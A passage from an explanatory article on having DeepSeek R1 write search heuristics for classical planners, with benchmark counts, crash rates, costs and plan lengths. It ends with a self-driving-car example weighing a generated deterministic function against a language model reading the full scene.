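| standard heuristic (FF) | Python | 243 |
| best traditional heuristic | C++ | 324 |
| best heuristic learned from training tasks | C++ | 371 |
| written by DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 |

DeepSeek R1's programs made up for running in a much slower planner than the C++ one. On Spanner, where a worker must collect tools along a one-way corridor, DeepSeek R1's program solved 70 tasks and the standard heuristic 30. But on Floortile it solved only 4, compared with 10 for the standard heuristic in the same planner. Testing the program on typical tasks would reveal such a weakness before anyone relied on it.

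Of the programs DeepSeek R1 wrote, 8.5% crashed on every training task, as did 64.5% of those written by a smaller 14-billion-parameter model. The selection step removed these programs, and discarding them wasted little money because all 200 of DeepSeek R1's programs cost about 6 dollars. DeepSeek R1 took five to seven hours per type of problem, which is acceptable when the answer isn't needed right away.

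A wrong heuristic could slow the search or lead to a needlessly long plan, but every plan the planner found was valid because it applied the exact rules at each step. In one type of problem, some plans had up to 1,500 steps, while the standard heuristic never produced one longer than 800.

For the car, a language model could write a function that calculates P(a) from measured distances and speeds. Engineers could run it on millions of recorded situations, look for cases where it gives "slower" almost no probability, and correct them. The function would always give the same output for the same measurements, take well under a millisecond, and be unaffected by text on signs. But it could use only the information in its inputs. A language model given the whole scene might recognise that a ball rolling into the road often means a child will follow, while a function that receives only vehicle positions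 and speeds could not account for the ball.
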